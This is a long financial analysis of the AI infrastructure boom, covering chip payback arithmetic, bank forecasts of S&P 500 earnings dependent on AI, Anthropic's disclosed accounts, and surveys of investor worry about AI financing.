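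Companies seem cautious. In May, Gartner (2026) described organizations that had little appetite for disruptive change, preferred small projects and struggled to prove that these were worth the money. Yet its analyst John Lovelock also called 2026 "the inflection year" for corporate spending on AI. Lovelock co-wrote the October research with two others, according to Dina (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending*, so a pessimist about returns can still expect customers to spend much more.

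A chip can't wait a decade for them. Suppose a data center buys a chip for $10,000 and the chip is worthless after five years. To return 12% a year, it must bring in $2,774 at the end of each year, after electricity and other running costs. The calculation discounts each payment by 12% for every year the owner has to wait:

2,774/1.12 + 2,774/1.12² + 2,774/1.12³ + 2,774/1.12⁴ + 2,774/1.12⁵ = 10,000

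If customers arrive two years late, the chip has only three years of useful life left to generate revenue. The table shows the return in this case, with a shorter delay, and with an asset that lasts longer.

| When the $2,774 a year arrives | Total received | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5, as planned | $13,870 | 12% |
| Half in years 1 and 2, then in full to year 5 | $11,096 | about 3% |
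| Nothing in years 1 and 2, then in full to year 5 | $8,322 | about −4.5% |
| Nothing in years 1 and 2, then in full to year 7 | $13,870 | about 7% |

With the full delay, the chip never earns back its price. To restore the 12% return, it would have to bring in $5,223 a year for its last three years, nearly twice the original plan, while competing with newer chips that do the same work more cheaply. Even the milder delay would ruin a neocloud that borrows at around 10%. In the last row, a chip that keeps earning through a seventh year makes a modest profit despite the same two-year delay, which is why the industry argues so much about how long chips stay useful.

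The chips already installed have customers. Like Rajadhyaksha, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that demand is outpacing investment in capacity, according to CFO Dive. The risk is greater for chips that companies buy in 2027 and 2028, when supply may catch up with demand. Rajadhyaksha expects overbuilding only after 2027, so he could accept much of the timing argument without changing his forecast.

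### Barclays's revenue projection

Barclays replies more directly by forecasting that the labs' combined revenue will reach $376 billion in 2027. According to 金融界's summary of the November 19 report, the bank expected this if American companies' revenue grew 10% and AI's share of their IT budgets rose from 5% to 7.5%.

The $376 billion is an increase of 174% from 2026, not from 2024 as the summary states. Barclays's August revenue figures, as 高 reports them, were $7 billion for 2024, $137 billion for 2026 and $690 billion for 2028. An increase from the 2024 figure to $376 billion would be more than fiftyfold.

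The two conditions don't produce 174% growth either. If IT budgets grow in line with company revenue, they rise by 10%. Increasing AI's share of those budgets from 5% to 7.5% would then raise AI spending by 65% in total (1.10 × 1.5 = 1.65). At that rate, the labs' revenue would reach about $226 billion, $150 billion short of the $376 billion forecast. With the same growth in budgets, AI's share would have to reach about 12.5% to meet the forecast.

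Barclays may instead have started from the size of the budgets. $376 billion would be 7.5% of a budget of about $5 trillion. In *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*, Gibson (2026) reports a Gartner forecast of $7.35 trillion for worldwide IT spending that year. A $5 trillion budget is conceivable for the world's businesses, though very large for American ones alone. But the same method implies that the labs would earn about $228 billion in 2026 (5% of just under $4.6 trillion), while Barclays expects $137 billion. The arithmetic as summarized does not hold, though the bank's full calculation may include something that the summary omits, such as consumer subscriptions.

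Even the rise to 7.5% is uncertain. Five weeks before the forecast, Barclays's own hardware analysts downgraded the equipment makers Dell, HPE and NetApp. According to Kobie (2026), in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*, they estimated that businesses spent just 5% of their IT budgets on AI and wrote that they "don't see a meaningful AI inflection yet". They thought the equipment makers' sales to corporate customers were strong mainly because memory chips were expensive. The November forecast depends on companies making the shift in 2027 that these analysts didn't see in October. Barclays's strategists also named price pressure from open-source models as a major risk to the labs' revenue. Mills reports that some of the companies adopting AI fastest are already turning to such models to cut costs.

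Barclays has better evidence on profit margins. In August it estimated that the labs' margin on running models for paying customers rose from the teens in 2025 to 50–65% or more in 2026. Training costs fell as a share of revenue, from 96% in 2024 to about 48% in 2026, and the bank expected 35% in 2027. Labs with these margins can pay more of their computing bills from sales and rely less on investors. Barclays analyst Ross Sandler expects the margins to fall as competition intensifies and computing power becomes more plentiful.

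The labs would still cover only part of the cost. If they earn $690 billion in 2028 and the cloud companies' AI revenue equals 73% of that, that revenue will be about $504 billion. Five of the biggest builders planned to spend $755 billion in 2026 alone. The builders spread that cost over several years and have other uses for the chips, including their own advertising and software businesses, but those uses have to earn a great deal for the spending to pay off.

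### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filing for its share sale showed third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

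These results support Barclays's $376 billion figure better than the bank's own conditions do. Growth of 174% a year is about 29% a quarter, and Anthropic was still growing much faster than that. But its quarterly growth rate had just dropped by two-thirds, and one very successful lab can take business from the others.

Anthropic's operating loss was about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that it lost more than $1.76 per dollar in 2025, so its finances have improved very quickly, even if the two measures differ somewhat. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Such charges made up $94 billion of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of the year, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly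 revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic's spending commitments are a more serious concern. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including the $70 billion due within 12 months. EconoTimes reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year.

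The first year looks manageable. If revenue grew by only 20% a quarter, the next four quarters would bring in about $109 billion, which is more than the $70 billion due. Anthropic has other costs, but it can also use money from its share sale. Paying for the later years depends on revenue continuing to grow long after the easiest customers have signed up.

The companies building the data centers expect income from these commitments, but some are conditional. Parekh reports that Anthropic can withdraw from a $45 billion agreement with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. A clause like this protects Anthropic from paying for capacity it doesn't receive, but leaves Nscale and its lenders with the cost of a delay.

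### Railroads, power stations and cables

Optimists and pessimists both compare the AI build-out with earlier construction booms. Parekh puts peak yearly investment at 0.5% of American GDP for electrification, 1.1% for the internet and telecoms, 2.2% for the railroads and 3.6% for AI.

The AI figure of 3.6% of GDP looks high. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, that is about $1.15 trillion, which is more than Gartner expects AI providers to spend worldwide in 2026. The figure may include power plants or a forecast of later spending. The $755 billion from the five large builders would be about 2.4% of GDP, slightly above the railroads' peak, and some of that money is spent abroad. By either figure, the AI boom is at least twice as large relative to the economy as the telecom boom was, so a sudden halt to construction could do more damage.

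The size of the spending is a poor guide to whether investors will get their money back. The banker Jay Cooke's firm collapsed in 1873 while trying to finance the Northern Pacific Railway, and the telecom company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Trains kept running on the railways, and internet traffic kept using the telecom networks. A technology can be as useful as its promoters hoped while many of its investors lose their money, which is roughly what Bernstein and Cummings expect from AI.

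The earlier booms also left behind railroad tracks and fiber-optic cables that last for decades, so a new owner could buy them cheaply from a bankrupt company and profit when traffic grew. Somebody who bought a failed data center in 2030 would get a building and a grid connection that might last as long, but would probably have to replace the chips.

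## How much of S&P 500 profit growth depends on AI

Barclays expects the companies that make chips and servers for data centers to provide most of the S&P 500's profit growth in 2027. These suppliers book their profit on delivery, regardless of who ends up owning the data centers. The bank gave several figures for their share of the growth between October 12 and November 19. Most are between 70% and 75%, but they don't all measure the same thing.

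### Barclays's versions of the figure

According to 李's *若芯片盈利下修15%，标普500还能维持两位数上涨？*, Barclays expected semiconductors and technology hardware to supply about 43% of the S&P 500's EPS growth in 2026 and about 70% in 2027. The two sectors make up 29% of the index by weight. Barclays's research report, dated October 12, also found that they accounted for about 75% of the increase in analysts' forecasts for 2027.

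Profit growth is easy to confuse with forecast revisions. Growth is the difference between what companies earn in 2026 and what they will earn in 2027. If analysts expected in January that the index would earn $400 in 2027, and by October they expected $420, the extra $20 is a revision, and its size depends on how wrong the January forecast was. If chip companies account for most of the revisions, forecasters have become more optimistic mainly about chips, and the index forecast now depends on that optimism being justified.

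On the podcast 16 days later, Altmann attributed 75% of the index's profit growth to the "AI ecosystem", and about two-thirds of the growth to semiconductors. He may have started from the bank's 70% and added businesses outside the two sectors, such as makers of electrical equipment. Or he may have remembered the 75% for revisions and applied it to growth. The first explanation is more charitable, and the later research fits it, but there is no official list of the companies in the "AI ecosystem".

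On November 16 Venu Krishna's team gave a much lower figure. 东方财富网's *巴克莱策略师预计标普500指数到2027年底有15%的上涨空间* (2026) reports that the strategists expected semiconductors and hardware to supply at least 50% of EPS growth in both 2027 and 2028, and thought this could be a systemic risk. They hadn't necessarily lowered their 2027 estimate, since "at least 50%" is a minimum covering both years. The November 19 report gives 50% for 2028 alone. 金融界 writes that semiconductors and hardware would each supply half of that year's growth, but that would leave nothing for any other company in the index, so 50% is almost certainly the combined figure.

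The November 19 report also added capital goods to the group, which brought its share of profit growth to 73% and its index weight to 32%.

| Date | Companies included | What the share measures | Share | Index weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 12 | Semiconductors and hardware | Profit growth in 2027 | About 70% | 29% |
| October 12 | Semiconductors and hardware | Upward revisions to 2027 forecasts | About 75% | 29% |
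| October 28 | "AI ecosystem" | Profit growth in 2027 | About 75% | Not stated |
| November 16 | Semiconductors and hardware | Profit growth in 2027 and 2028 | At least 50% | Not stated |
| November 19 | Semiconductors, hardware and capital goods | Expected profit growth | 73% | 32% |

Sectors are a crude way to count AI profits. Hardware includes Apple, which earns most of its money from phones, and capital goods include companies that make tractors and aircraft parts. The three sectors leave out Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which index providers classify as software, communication services and retail companies. These errors partly cancel out. The sector figures do measure profit from selling equipment well, and that profit would disappear first if the AI buildout slowed.

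The phrase "KOSPI-fication", which came up in Altmann's interview, refers to this concentration. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which dominate the South Korean index, both make memory chips, so buying a fund of Korean shares is largely a bet on memory prices. When those prices slumped in 2023, SK Hynix made a large loss and Samsung's operating profit fell by about 85%. Investors usually buy the S&P 500 to avoid that risk, because a slump in one industry may not affect the others.

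The American index is still far more diversified by weight than the Korean one, but its profit growth is less diversified. According to 东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026), Goldman Sachs found in a December note that ten companies would supply 68% of the S&P 500's profit growth in 2027 and 59% in 2028, based on analysts' consensus forecasts. Two designers of AI chips would supply 30% of the growth in 2028, with 21% from Nvidia and 9% from Broadcom. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon would add 6% each.

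### One-time gains in the 2026 figures

Goldman Sachs's own estimate of AI's contribution is much lower than Altmann's. The bank says on its website that it expects the beneficiaries of AI spending to account for roughly half of the index's profit growth in both 2026 and 2027. These are mainly semiconductor companies, with some hardware, industrial and utility companies, so the group resembles Barclays's. The two banks may disagree about how much these companies will earn, but much of the gap may come from unusual profits that Amazon and Alphabet reported in 2026.

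Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in other technology businesses. When the value of such a stake rises, accounting rules can require the owner to add the increase to its profit, even if it hasn't sold the stake. In the second quarter, Amazon recorded a gain of $53.4 billion, largely on its stake in Anthropic, and Alphabet recorded a gain of about $99 billion, primarily on its stake in SpaceX, according to Axios' *The AI-driven boom in profits comes with some caveats*. With about 62% of companies having reported, the index's profits were 47.4% higher than a year earlier, or 28.8% higher without Alphabet and Amazon. Goldman kept both companies and removed only the income from private stakes, which gave growth of 31%, according to Investing.com's *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026).

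These gains make profit growth look stronger in 2026 and weaker in 2027. For example, a company might earn $100 from its business in 2026 and book a $20 gain on a stake. If its business earns $115 in 2027 and the stake's value doesn't change, its reported profit falls by 4%, even though its business earnings grew by 15%.

Goldman's forecasts show the same effect for the whole index. In November, the bank expected earnings to grow 36% in 2026 and 11% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). In December, it explicitly excluded the gains on stakes and expected growth of about 30% in 2026 and 18% in 2027. It also forecast 11% growth in 2028, to $460 per share, which implies about $414 for 2027 and $351 for 2026. If the November forecast included the gains and also put 2027 earnings at $414, its figure for 2026 was about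 $373, and the gains would be worth about $22 per share.

That amount is plausible. One dollar of index EPS corresponds to roughly $8.5 billion of profit, so Amazon's and Alphabet's second-quarter gains alone would come to about $18 of EPS before tax.

Barclays's 2026 EPS estimate of $377 probably includes gains of this kind too. In June, according to Parameter, the bank put 2025 EPS at $279, which makes the 2026 increase 35%. That is close to Goldman's 36% with the gains and well above its 30% without them. If $22 of the $377 won't recur, the underlying figure is $355, and the rise to $434 in 2027 is $79 instead of $57. Altmann's 75% of the $57 rise is about $43, which is only 54% of $79 and close to Goldman's "roughly half".

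The calculation assumes that chip companies recorded few such gains and that the 2027 forecast contains no new ones, so 54% is only an estimate. Still, it suggests that the two banks expect similar earnings from the AI suppliers but divide them by different totals. The gains may also explain why Altmann's figure for the broad "ecosystem" is only a little above the bank's figure for chips and hardware, even if it includes the hyperscalers. After their windfalls in 2026, Amazon and Alphabet have less reported growth to contribute in 2027.

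The 75% therefore makes growth in the rest of the market look weaker than it is. Goldman found that the median company outside the energy sector raised its profit by 14% in the second quarter. In *A Broader Foundation for Earnings Growth*, published after the first-quarter results, BNY expected profits in the broader market to grow by more than 10% in both 2026 and 2027, and argued that worries about concentration might be unfounded. Goldman is less hopeful about the next year because it expects weaker consumer spending, high input costs and fading stimulus from tax cuts to weigh on companies that don't benefit from AI investment.

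Correcting the percentage doesn't make the forecast any safer, however. The index still needs the $43 to reach $434.

### If AI profits fall short

Barclays doesn't publish the share of 2026 profit that comes from Altmann's AI ecosystem, so this example assumes 35%, or $132 of the $377. The other companies earn the remaining $245. If the index reaches $434 and AI supplies 75% of the increase, AI companies' profit rises by 32%, to $175, and everyone else's by 6%, to $259.

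The table keeps the other companies at $259 and changes only what happens to AI profits. The amounts are rounded.

| AI companies' profit in 2027 | AI profit per index share | Index EPS | Index growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 32%, as forecast | $175 | $434 | 15% |
| Rises 16%, half as fast | $153 | $413 | 9% |
| Stays the same | $132 | $391 | 4% |
| Falls 10% | $119 | $378 | Near zero |

The results for slower growth and no growth don't depend on the assumed 35% AI share. If AI companies are expected to add $43 and add nothing, the index ends up $43 short whether they started at $80 or $180. The share matters only if AI companies' profits fall. A 10% fall would leave the index's profit growing by about 2% with an AI share of 20%, but shrinking by about 1% with a share of 50%.

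A share below 35% is quite possible. In the consensus figures that Goldman cited, the profits of companies benefiting from AI capex grow 106% in 2026 and 54% in 2027. A group growing by 54% needs to earn only $79 in 2026, or 21% of the index's profit, to add $43 the next year. But profits that double in one year can fall by much more than 10% in another.

商傳媒's *高盛：AI投資撐起半數美股獲利* (2026) reports that Goldman's chief US equity strategist, Ben Snider, warned in September that profit margins at chip companies had risen so steeply that the whole index was exposed to a fall in chip prices. Prices could fall if AI construction slowed, manufacturers added supply or technology improved. In Goldman's adverse scenario, S&P 500 profits would be about 10% lower. Taking 10% off Barclays's $434 leaves $391, which is close to the figure in the row where AI profits stay the same.

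Holding the other companies at $259 is generous, since some of them sell to AI companies' employees and shareholders. But the 6% figure slightly understates their growth, because it is measured from a 2026 total that includes the gains at Amazon and Alphabet. Without those gains, estimated at $22, a 2027 figure of $391 would be 10% above the previous year. Investors who look past one-time items might take that result fairly calmly, though anyone who bought at prices that assumed $434 would still have overpaid.

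How much they lose also depends on the price-to-earnings multiple. 中金在线's *高盛：2028年盈利担忧正在压制估值* (2026) reports that Goldman would consider 17 times earnings reasonable, at current interest rates and inflation, if companies' return on equity fell from its record high to its ten-year average. Return on equity is profit as a percentage of the money shareholders have invested in a company, and a collapse in chip margins would lower it. At 17 times earnings of $391 a share, the index would stand at about 6,650, nearly a quarter below Barclays's 2027 target of 8,700.

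### Why slower growth in spending is enough

Slower growth in AI spending is enough to hurt profits, even if spending doesn't fall, because of how companies account for equipment. In the earlier example, the buyer charged a single $10 billion chip order against profit in yearly installments, known as depreciation. When companies keep buying, each new purchase adds its own yearly charge to those from earlier purchases.

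Barclays's data center forecast provides realistic growth rates. According to 赵's *数据中心扩张急刹车？*, the bank expects annual capacity additions outside China to grow by more than 100% in 2026 and about 35% in 2027, then stay roughly flat in 2028. Countries outside China would still add about as much capacity in 2028 as in 2027.

Suppose equipment orders follow the same path, starting from $10 billion in 2025. As in the earlier example, chip makers keep 60% of the price as profit, and cloud companies spread the cost over five years, beginning in the year of purchase.

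| Year | Orders | Chip makers' profit | Cloud companies' depreciation | Combined effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion | +$4.0 billion |
| 2026 | $20.0 billion | $12.0 billion | $6.0 billion | +$6.0 billion |
| 2027 | $27.0 billion | $16.2 billion | $11.4 billion | +$4.8 billion |
| 2028 | $27.0 billion | $16.2 billion | $16.8 billion | −$0.6 billion |

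In 2027 the cloud companies order 35% more than in 2026, yet the combined boost to profit shrinks. A year later the boost has gone, even though orders are at a record level. The chip makers haven't lost any sales, but depreciation has caught up with their profit. If orders stayed at $27 billion a year, depreciation would keep rising until 2031, when it would equal the full $27 billion. The combined effect would then be a loss of $10.8 billion, the cost of making the chips. Some of the profit in the early years was real profit on real sales, but the combined accounts had not yet recorded most of the cost.

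The table leaves out what the cloud companies earn by renting out the chips. That income has to grow by $6.6 billion between 2026 and 2028 to keep the combined effect at its 2026 level, so the profit forecast depends partly on whether AI revenue can pay for the spending. The index's profit can rise while orders are doubling even if the chips sit idle, but once orders level off, it can rise only if customers pay to use the chips.

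Goldman expects something similar on a much larger scale. Snider predicted in September that the lift from AI would fade as capex growth slowed and companies began to record the depreciation. Consensus forecasts may already show the first signs of this. Cloud revenue has grown faster in recent quarters, according to Goldman's December note, but analysts expect hardly any acceleration in the large cloud companies' profits.

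### Capacity and chip sales

Barclays expects about 25 gigawatts of new data-center capacity to open outside China in 2027 (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), with hyperscalers responsible for more than 60%. It attributes the slowdown to shortages of land, grid connections and equipment, made worse by tighter financing, and does not think the forecast means that chip demand is about to weaken. The bank assumes other developers will complete only about 40% of the projects in their pipelines. It singled out CoreWeave's talks with investors as a sign of the pressure on financing, since the company wants to add five gigawatts by 2030.

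Hyperscalers still want more chips than they can get, so if a neocloud abandons a project, its chips can go to Microsoft. Barclays therefore recommended semiconductor shares in the same report that predicted the slowdown, but was more cautious about makers of heavy power equipment.

Spending can also grow faster than capacity because each gigawatt is getting more expensive. Goldman expects global AI investment to rise 64%, from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027. In September it had forecast nearly $1 trillion for 2026 and about $1.4 trillion for 2027. If Barclays is right that about 18.5 gigawatts will open in 2026 and 25 in 2027, investment per gigawatt will rise from about $60 billion to $72 billion. This comparison is rough because the two banks' figures cover different regions and companies pay for some equipment long before a site opens. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief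 executive, also pointed to rising costs, estimating that a one-gigawatt data center could soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion.

Barclays has a decent answer for 2027, because most of the capacity due that year is already under construction and rising costs per gigawatt mean more revenue for suppliers. Sales outside the United States also offer some protection against the data-center moratoriums that several newly elected governors have proposed. Chip companies earned 69% of their revenue abroad over the past three years, according to 金融界. This protection may be smaller than it looks, because a chip sold to a server factory in Taiwan can count as a foreign sale even if it is later installed in a Virginia data center.

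The answer works less well for 2028. Analysts expect the profits of AI-capex beneficiaries to grow another 26% that year. If new capacity is flat, these companies have to earn about 26% more on every new gigawatt or sell a lot of replacement chips for existing sites. Rising prices could provide that growth for a while. But a customer that already pays $72 billion for a gigawatt has more reason each year to look for a cheaper supplier, and Goldman thinks the chip makers' profit margins are what is most likely to fall.

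Barclays expects the hyperscalers to do 55% of their 2027 capex in the second half of the year, and 29% in the fourth quarter alone. If they kept up the fourth-quarter pace through 2028, they would spend 16% more than in 2027. To keep 2028 spending flat, they would have to cut that quarterly pace by about 14%, and suppliers would notice the cut well before it appeared in the yearly totals. The late schedule also makes the 2027 forecast less certain, because the hyperscalers can still change their plans for much of the spending in the middle of the year.

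Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, described how that might happen in his column for The Jakarta Post. The hyperscalers' customers can easily switch from one AI model to another, but the hyperscalers must still pay for their data centers. Their margins could shrink until some of them make losses, unless they cut capex. If they do cut it, revenue drops sharply at the chip makers, which supply most of the index's profit growth.

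Klement calculated in August that S&P 500 profits were almost 60% above their long-term trend. Their previous post-war high was 44% above it. If analysts' forecasts proved right, profits would be more than 85% above trend in 2027 and 100% above it by the middle of 2028. Returning to trend from 60% above it would mean a fall of more than a third, far worse than anything in the worked example. Trend lines are a weak guide to when profits will fall, though, since profits had already passed the old record when Klement wrote and continued to rise.

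### Goldman's view of 2028

Most of the investors Goldman talked to shared Barclays's confidence about 2027. They trusted that planned data centers would support spending and profits that year. They were much less sure about 2028 and questioned whether companies could keep investing and whether chip makers could stay as profitable with more competition and supply.

Goldman's December forecast of $460 for 2028 is about 8% below the consensus of $499. It assumes that the boost from AI capex fades gradually, that chip margins slip a little in 2028, and that profits outside AI infrastructure grow solidly, though less than other analysts expect. Goldman points out that the consensus also assumes a gradual fade. The bank thinks profits could fall much further short of the consensus if AI spending dropped substantially or if chip margins returned to their historical average.

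As the fade continues, Goldman expects profits to depend more on what companies gain from using AI. The early effects could be positive or negative. Running AI models currently costs S&P 500 companies less than 0.5% of their revenue. If a company keeps 14 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, spending another half a cent on AI cuts its profit by about 4%, unless the tools save money elsewhere or bring in new customers. Nearly 70% of respondents to an IT spending survey that Goldman published in May also expected AI to increase their security budgets. The revenue that AI labs and cloud companies need is an expense for the other companies in the index, so those companies have to become more productive before the index as a whole benefits.

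### Barclays's stress tests

The October Barclays report that 李 summarized used two scenarios to examine what would happen if the bank's chip forecasts were too high. In the first, semiconductor companies earn 15% less than forecast in 2027 while other companies meet their forecasts, and S&P 500 profits still grow by double digits, faster than their long-term trend. In the second, semiconductor profits are 10% below forecast and other companies' profits are 2% below, and S&P 500 profits grow at close to their trend rate.

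金融界's summary of the November report is more precise and more reassuring. It says the index's earnings would still grow by 14.6% after a 15% cut to chip profits. Barclays forecasts 15% growth, so chips seem almost irrelevant.

The 14.6% figure can't be right if it compares 2027 with 2026. Growth of 14.6% from $377 gives $432, which is $2 less than $434. If that $2 is 15% of the chip companies' profit, they earn just $13 per index share, or 3% of the total. But Altmann expected semiconductors to supply about two-thirds of the $57 increase, or $38, which is impossible if they earn only $13 in 2027. Even if they had earned nothing in 2026, a 15% cut to their 2027 profit would lower the index's profit by nearly $6 per share and reduce its growth to 13.6%.

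More likely, Barclays measured the cut from a higher starting forecast, which neither 金融界 nor 李 gives. Other forecasters' figures differed. Deutsche Bank expected EPS of $430 in 2027, up 19%, according to EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027* (2026). MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026) reported in December that analysts' estimates collected by the data company FactSet implied growth of 16.5%, from $367.07 to $427.70. The table shows how much of the index's 2027 profit would have to come from chips, under each possible starting forecast, for a 15% cut to leave growth of 14.6%.

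| Growth before the cut | Where that growth rate comes from | Chip share of 2027 profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Barclays, $377 to $434 | 3% |
| 16.5% | FactSet | 11% |
| 18% | Goldman, excluding gains on stakes | 19% |
| 19% | Deutsche Bank | 25% |
| 22% | Barclays, with an estimated $22 of gains removed from 2026 | 41% |

Chips' actual share of the index's profit is probably around 25%. If semiconductor profits grow by 54% in 2027, the consensus rate for all AI-capex beneficiaries, and that growth adds $38, they rise from about $70 to $108. If they double instead, the same $38 increase would bring them to $76, or about 18% of the index's profit. A starting forecast of 18% or 19% fits that range, and the others don't. For the stress test, Barclays may have used consensus estimates or a 2026 figure without some of the one-time gains, instead of its own $377.

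The reported growth in the scenario where profit cuts spread beyond chips is harder to explain. If chips account for 25% of profit, cutting chip profits by 10% and all other profits by 2% lowers the index's profit by 4%, almost the same as cutting chip profits alone by 15%. If the chips-only cut leaves 14.6% growth, the broader cut should leave a little over 14%, which is not close to the long-term trend. Barclays may have used different starting forecasts in October and November, or a detail may be missing from the summaries.

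A 15% shortfall in chip profits would lower the index's profit growth by roughly four percentage points, whatever the starting point. Using the bank's figures of $377 and $434, growth would fall to about 11%. That is consistent with the October description of a double-digit result, and it shows the risk better than the 14.6% figure.

Barclays based the 15% on past forecast errors. It compared analysts' forecasts as of September 30 each year with what companies earned in the following fiscal year. Over 20 years, semiconductors had the largest average error of any sector in the index. Chip profits depend on other companies' capex, supply and demand for memory, and what customers want, all of which can change within months. In the worst cases, analysts overestimated chip profits by about 15% to 25%. These included the personal computer slump of the early 2010s, which left manufacturers with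 too much supply, and the disruption from tariffs late in that decade.

So the stress test uses the mild end of the range. Assuming again that chip companies earn a quarter of the index's profit, a 25% shortfall would cut growth to about 8%. The 2027 forecasts also start from a high point, because chip companies' pricing power and expected profits had reached multi-year highs before Barclays ran the test.

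Analysts are also usually too optimistic about the index as a whole. FactSet found that over the past 25 years their start-of-year forecasts exceeded the final result by 5.9% on average and were too high in 16 years. An error of that size would reduce FactSet's 2027 figure to about $404, or 10% growth. In Goldman's data, which cover 35 years, results typically fell 5% to 10% short of what analysts had expected two years earlier.

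During the AI boom, however, forecasts have been too low. Barclays raised its 2026 forecast from $321 to $337 in June and to $377 by November, though some of the increase came from gains on stakes. Snider noted that analysts had underestimated capex in each of the past three years and thought they might be doing so again for 2027. An investor who had cut every chip forecast by 15% since 2023 would have missed a great deal of profit.

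Barclays left the global financial crisis and the recovery from it out of the 15% to 25% range, which is a more serious limitation than the range's age. It presumably did so because errors from those years would have outweighed the rest. Altmann warned about customers losing access to money, and the financial crisis is the only period in the 20 years when that happened on a large scale. The PC slump and the tariff dispute hit chip companies while their customers could still borrow.

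## Whether the 60% answer shows complacency

A majority of the investors in Barclays's survey, 60%, saw AI financing as a problem. Rijo writes "only" 60%, which implies that the share would have been higher if investors were alert to the risk. Complacency also depends on how much of the risk investors own and what return they demand for it, and an opinion survey doesn't measure either.

### What figure to expect

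The case for calling 60% low starts with lending in October. Mills reported on the 16th that financiers were openly starting to doubt that AI spending could pay off. New AI debt had fallen by 80% in three months. Parekh quotes a data-center executive who told the *Financial Times*, "It's much harder today to finance a data centre." If Barclays asked about this in late October, 40% of professional investors had missed the news.

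The figure looks unremarkable if respondents were thinking of their own holdings. Caldecott (2026), in *What do investors believe about AI?*, names seven technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, that make up roughly 20% of the MSCI World, an index of companies in developed countries. A pension fund that invests in this index has far more money in Microsoft than in CoreWeave. Its managers could know about CoreWeave's difficulties and still answer that financing was not a problem, because Microsoft can pay for much of its construction itself. They would be a little too relaxed, because the fund also holds Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that depend on loans.

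The mix of respondents could change the result just as much. Suppose 80% of the investors who lend to AI companies see a problem, but only 40% of those who own the shares do. The result would be 60% with equal numbers of each, 70% with three lenders for every shareholder, and 50% with three shareholders for every lender.

Many respondents may not have had a settled opinion. Caldecott thinks few investors have worked out what they believe about AI, and fewer still have written it down. The wording of a question easily sways people without a firm view.

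### Bank of America's questions

Bank of America surveys fund managers every month and asks about AI in several ways, so its results show how wording affects the answers. Between October 2 and 8, it questioned 161 managers who ran $453 billion, according to 金融界. About 45% expected an AI bubble in 2027, and 42% did not. But Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) reports that only 23% in October called an AI bubble the biggest tail risk, an unlikely event that would do great damage.

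The same managers were about half as likely to pick the bubble when they had to choose the biggest danger. In September and October, 31% to 33% chose a disorderly rise in bond yields, the most common answer, but managers who feared both could choose only one.

The next survey ran from November 6 to 12, after the midterm elections, and covered 169 managers overseeing $461 billion, according to Bloomberg's report in the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan*. The table also includes figures from the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* and from the HedgeCo article *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

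| Subject of the question, November 2026 | Answer | Share of managers |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest tail risk | An AI bubble | 34% |
| Likeliest source of a credit event | AI hyperscalers' bonds | 38% |
| Whether companies invest too much | Too much, minus those who disagreed | 38% |
| Capex plans over the next six months | At least one AI hyperscaler will announce a cut | 52% |
| What companies should do with capital spending | Increase it | 16% |

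The credit-event question, which sounds closest to Barclays's, is about where trouble would begin. So a manager who thinks a wave of defaults is very unlikely can still pick the hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source. EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026) likewise warns that the bank's two AI risk rankings address different questions.

The tail-risk list is a better comparison. In November, the second most common choice was that cloud companies would struggle to carry their growing debts. Its share must lie between the 34% for an AI bubble and the 13% for bond yields, which had dropped down the list. So between 47% and 68% of the managers named one of these two AI dangers as their greatest fear. Presumably more would have called AI financing "a problem" if the bank had asked only that, so 60% would have been a fairly low result by mid-November. It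 might have been a high one in early October, when far fewer managers put an AI bubble first.

Different questions can also make two surveys seem to show a change of mind. 金融界's *美银9月全球基金经理调查* (2026) reports that 79% of 190 managers surveyed in September expected no cut in the hyperscalers' capex during 2026. In November, 52% expected a cut. Managers had become more doubtful, but the November question covered six months instead of less than four, and a cut announced by just one company would count.

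A majority of investors had also been worried before. In November 2025, 53% of the managers in the bank's survey said AI shares were already in a bubble, according to Fortune (2025), while overall optimism was at its highest since February of that year.

### The Federal Reserve and Morningstar

Twice a year, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks professionals at banks, broker-dealers, investment funds and advisory firms what they see as the main risks to US financial stability. In September and October 2026, 20 of 23 respondents named AI. International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026) reports this as 87%, followed by a fall in the prices of risky assets at 52%. The Federal Reserve published the results on November 13 in its Financial Stability Report.

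The share naming AI had grown quickly, from 9% in spring 2025, according to LongPort, to 30% that autumn. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* reports that 10 of the 20 people staff questioned in March and April 2026 named AI.

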